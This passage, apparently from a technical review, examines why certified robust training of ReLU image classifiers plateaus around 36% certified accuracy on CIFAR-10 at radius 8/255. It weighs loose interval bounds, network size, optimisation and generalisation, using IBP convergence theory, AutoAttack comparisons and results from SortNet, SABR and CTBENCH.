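In one setting, gradient descent provably finds a network with good interval bounds. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a randomly initialised ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with IBP and the logistic loss. If the network is sufficiently wide and the perturbation radius is sufficiently small, then with high probability the robust training error converges to zero at a linear rate, meaning that it shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

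The condition on the radius is unsurprising for such networks, because IBP cannot certify a network with one hidden layer and outputs of moderate size on a long row of points with alternating labels at a fixed radius. The theorem also covers only training images. It shows that IBP training need not fail, but it does not predict the certified accuracy of a seven-layer network on new images at radius 8/255.

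### Loose bounds or fragile networks?

Attacks on the trained networks help to separate the possible causes. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under it is an upper limit on what any verifier can certify. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network classifies 36.69% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier α,β-CROWN certifies 35.84%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points. The network either misclassifies the other 63% of the images without any perturbation or changes its prediction when they are perturbed.

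Loose bounds on the finished network therefore explain almost none of the shortfall at this radius. They matter somewhat more at 2/255, where 68.39% of the images survive the attacks but only 65.08% are certified. Any larger harm from intervals must occur during training, when they restrict the weights.

The AD-CERT teacher gives an idea of how large that harm is, because it has the same architecture but its training uses no intervals:

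| Network, radius 8/255 | Standard accuracy | Survives AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT network | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teacher's certified accuracy comes from only ten images, and the verifier certified none of them within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested his own teacher on 500 images at this radius and also certified none.

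Making the network certifiable lowers its standard accuracy by 20 points but its accuracy under attack by only 5. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies more than 95% of images correctly, so most of the gap between 95% and 36% remains even when training doesn't use intervals. Robustness at 8/255 is difficult for this architecture to learn, even when it doesn't have to be certified.

### Is there a limit for ReLU networks at 8/255?

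SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255, about 4.5 points more than the best ReLU network in the table, with similar standard accuracy. De Palma suspects that "ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this regime".

SortNet computes a continuous function, so the interval theorem applies to the lead it gives each class over the others. With a small enough tolerance, some ReLU network matches these leads so closely that IBP certifies the same 40.39% of the test images. The network also agrees with SortNet on new images, except where the lead is tiny, so the match is not limited to the test set. Any limit that keeps ReLU networks below this level must therefore come from their size or from the training method.

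The evidence on size is mixed. Mao and colleagues found that wider networks help. Kaulen and colleagues compared five architectures at 2/255 and also got very strong results from a wide seven-layer network. But more than half of the best trade-offs for SABR came from the standard version, and a five-layer network gave one each for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. They note that their 300-second limit per image may have favoured smaller networks. All these networks are tiny compared with the theorem's constructions. Even the earlier network that memorises the CIFAR-10 training images needs about 614 million ReLUs, while the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has 230,000. The experiments therefore show that moderate changes in size bring moderate gains, but not what a much larger network could do.

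Poor optimisation held back some earlier results. Kaulen and colleagues retuned SABR on Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, raising its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 28.86% and its standard accuracy from 30.58% to 40.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same search raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP only from 35.28% to 35.35%. If bad settings were the main problem there too, 300 training runs should have produced larger gains. A different loss or optimisation method could still succeed, since the search varied only the settings of existing methods.

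### Training images and test images

The existence and convergence results concern a fixed set of training images, while the published percentages are for test images. Certified accuracy on the training images would help to separate the explanations. If it were close to 100%, the network would have enough capacity and the optimiser would have succeeded, so the remaining problem would be generalisation. If it were close to 36%, the network would not have fitted even the training images.

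The main comparisons in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, De Palma's paper and the study by Kaulen and colleagues give accuracy only for test images, so the evidence on how well the networks fit their training images is indirect. Some of it suggests that they fit poorly. *CTBENCH* reports that reducing regularisation, the pressure towards simpler networks, is crucial for certified training, especially at large radii. A network that already fitted its training images would usually benefit from more regularisation. The gains from greater width also suggest a poor fit.

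Other findings suggest that poor generalisation also plays a part. Gowal and colleagues found that networks generalise better when the training radius is larger than the test radius. De Palma cites work in which extra generated images improved the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks, so a shortage of data limits at least that architecture. *CTBENCH* found that certified models share many of their mistakes. This suggests that some images are hard for all current methods, but it doesn't show whether those images are hard to learn robustly or unlike anything in the training set.
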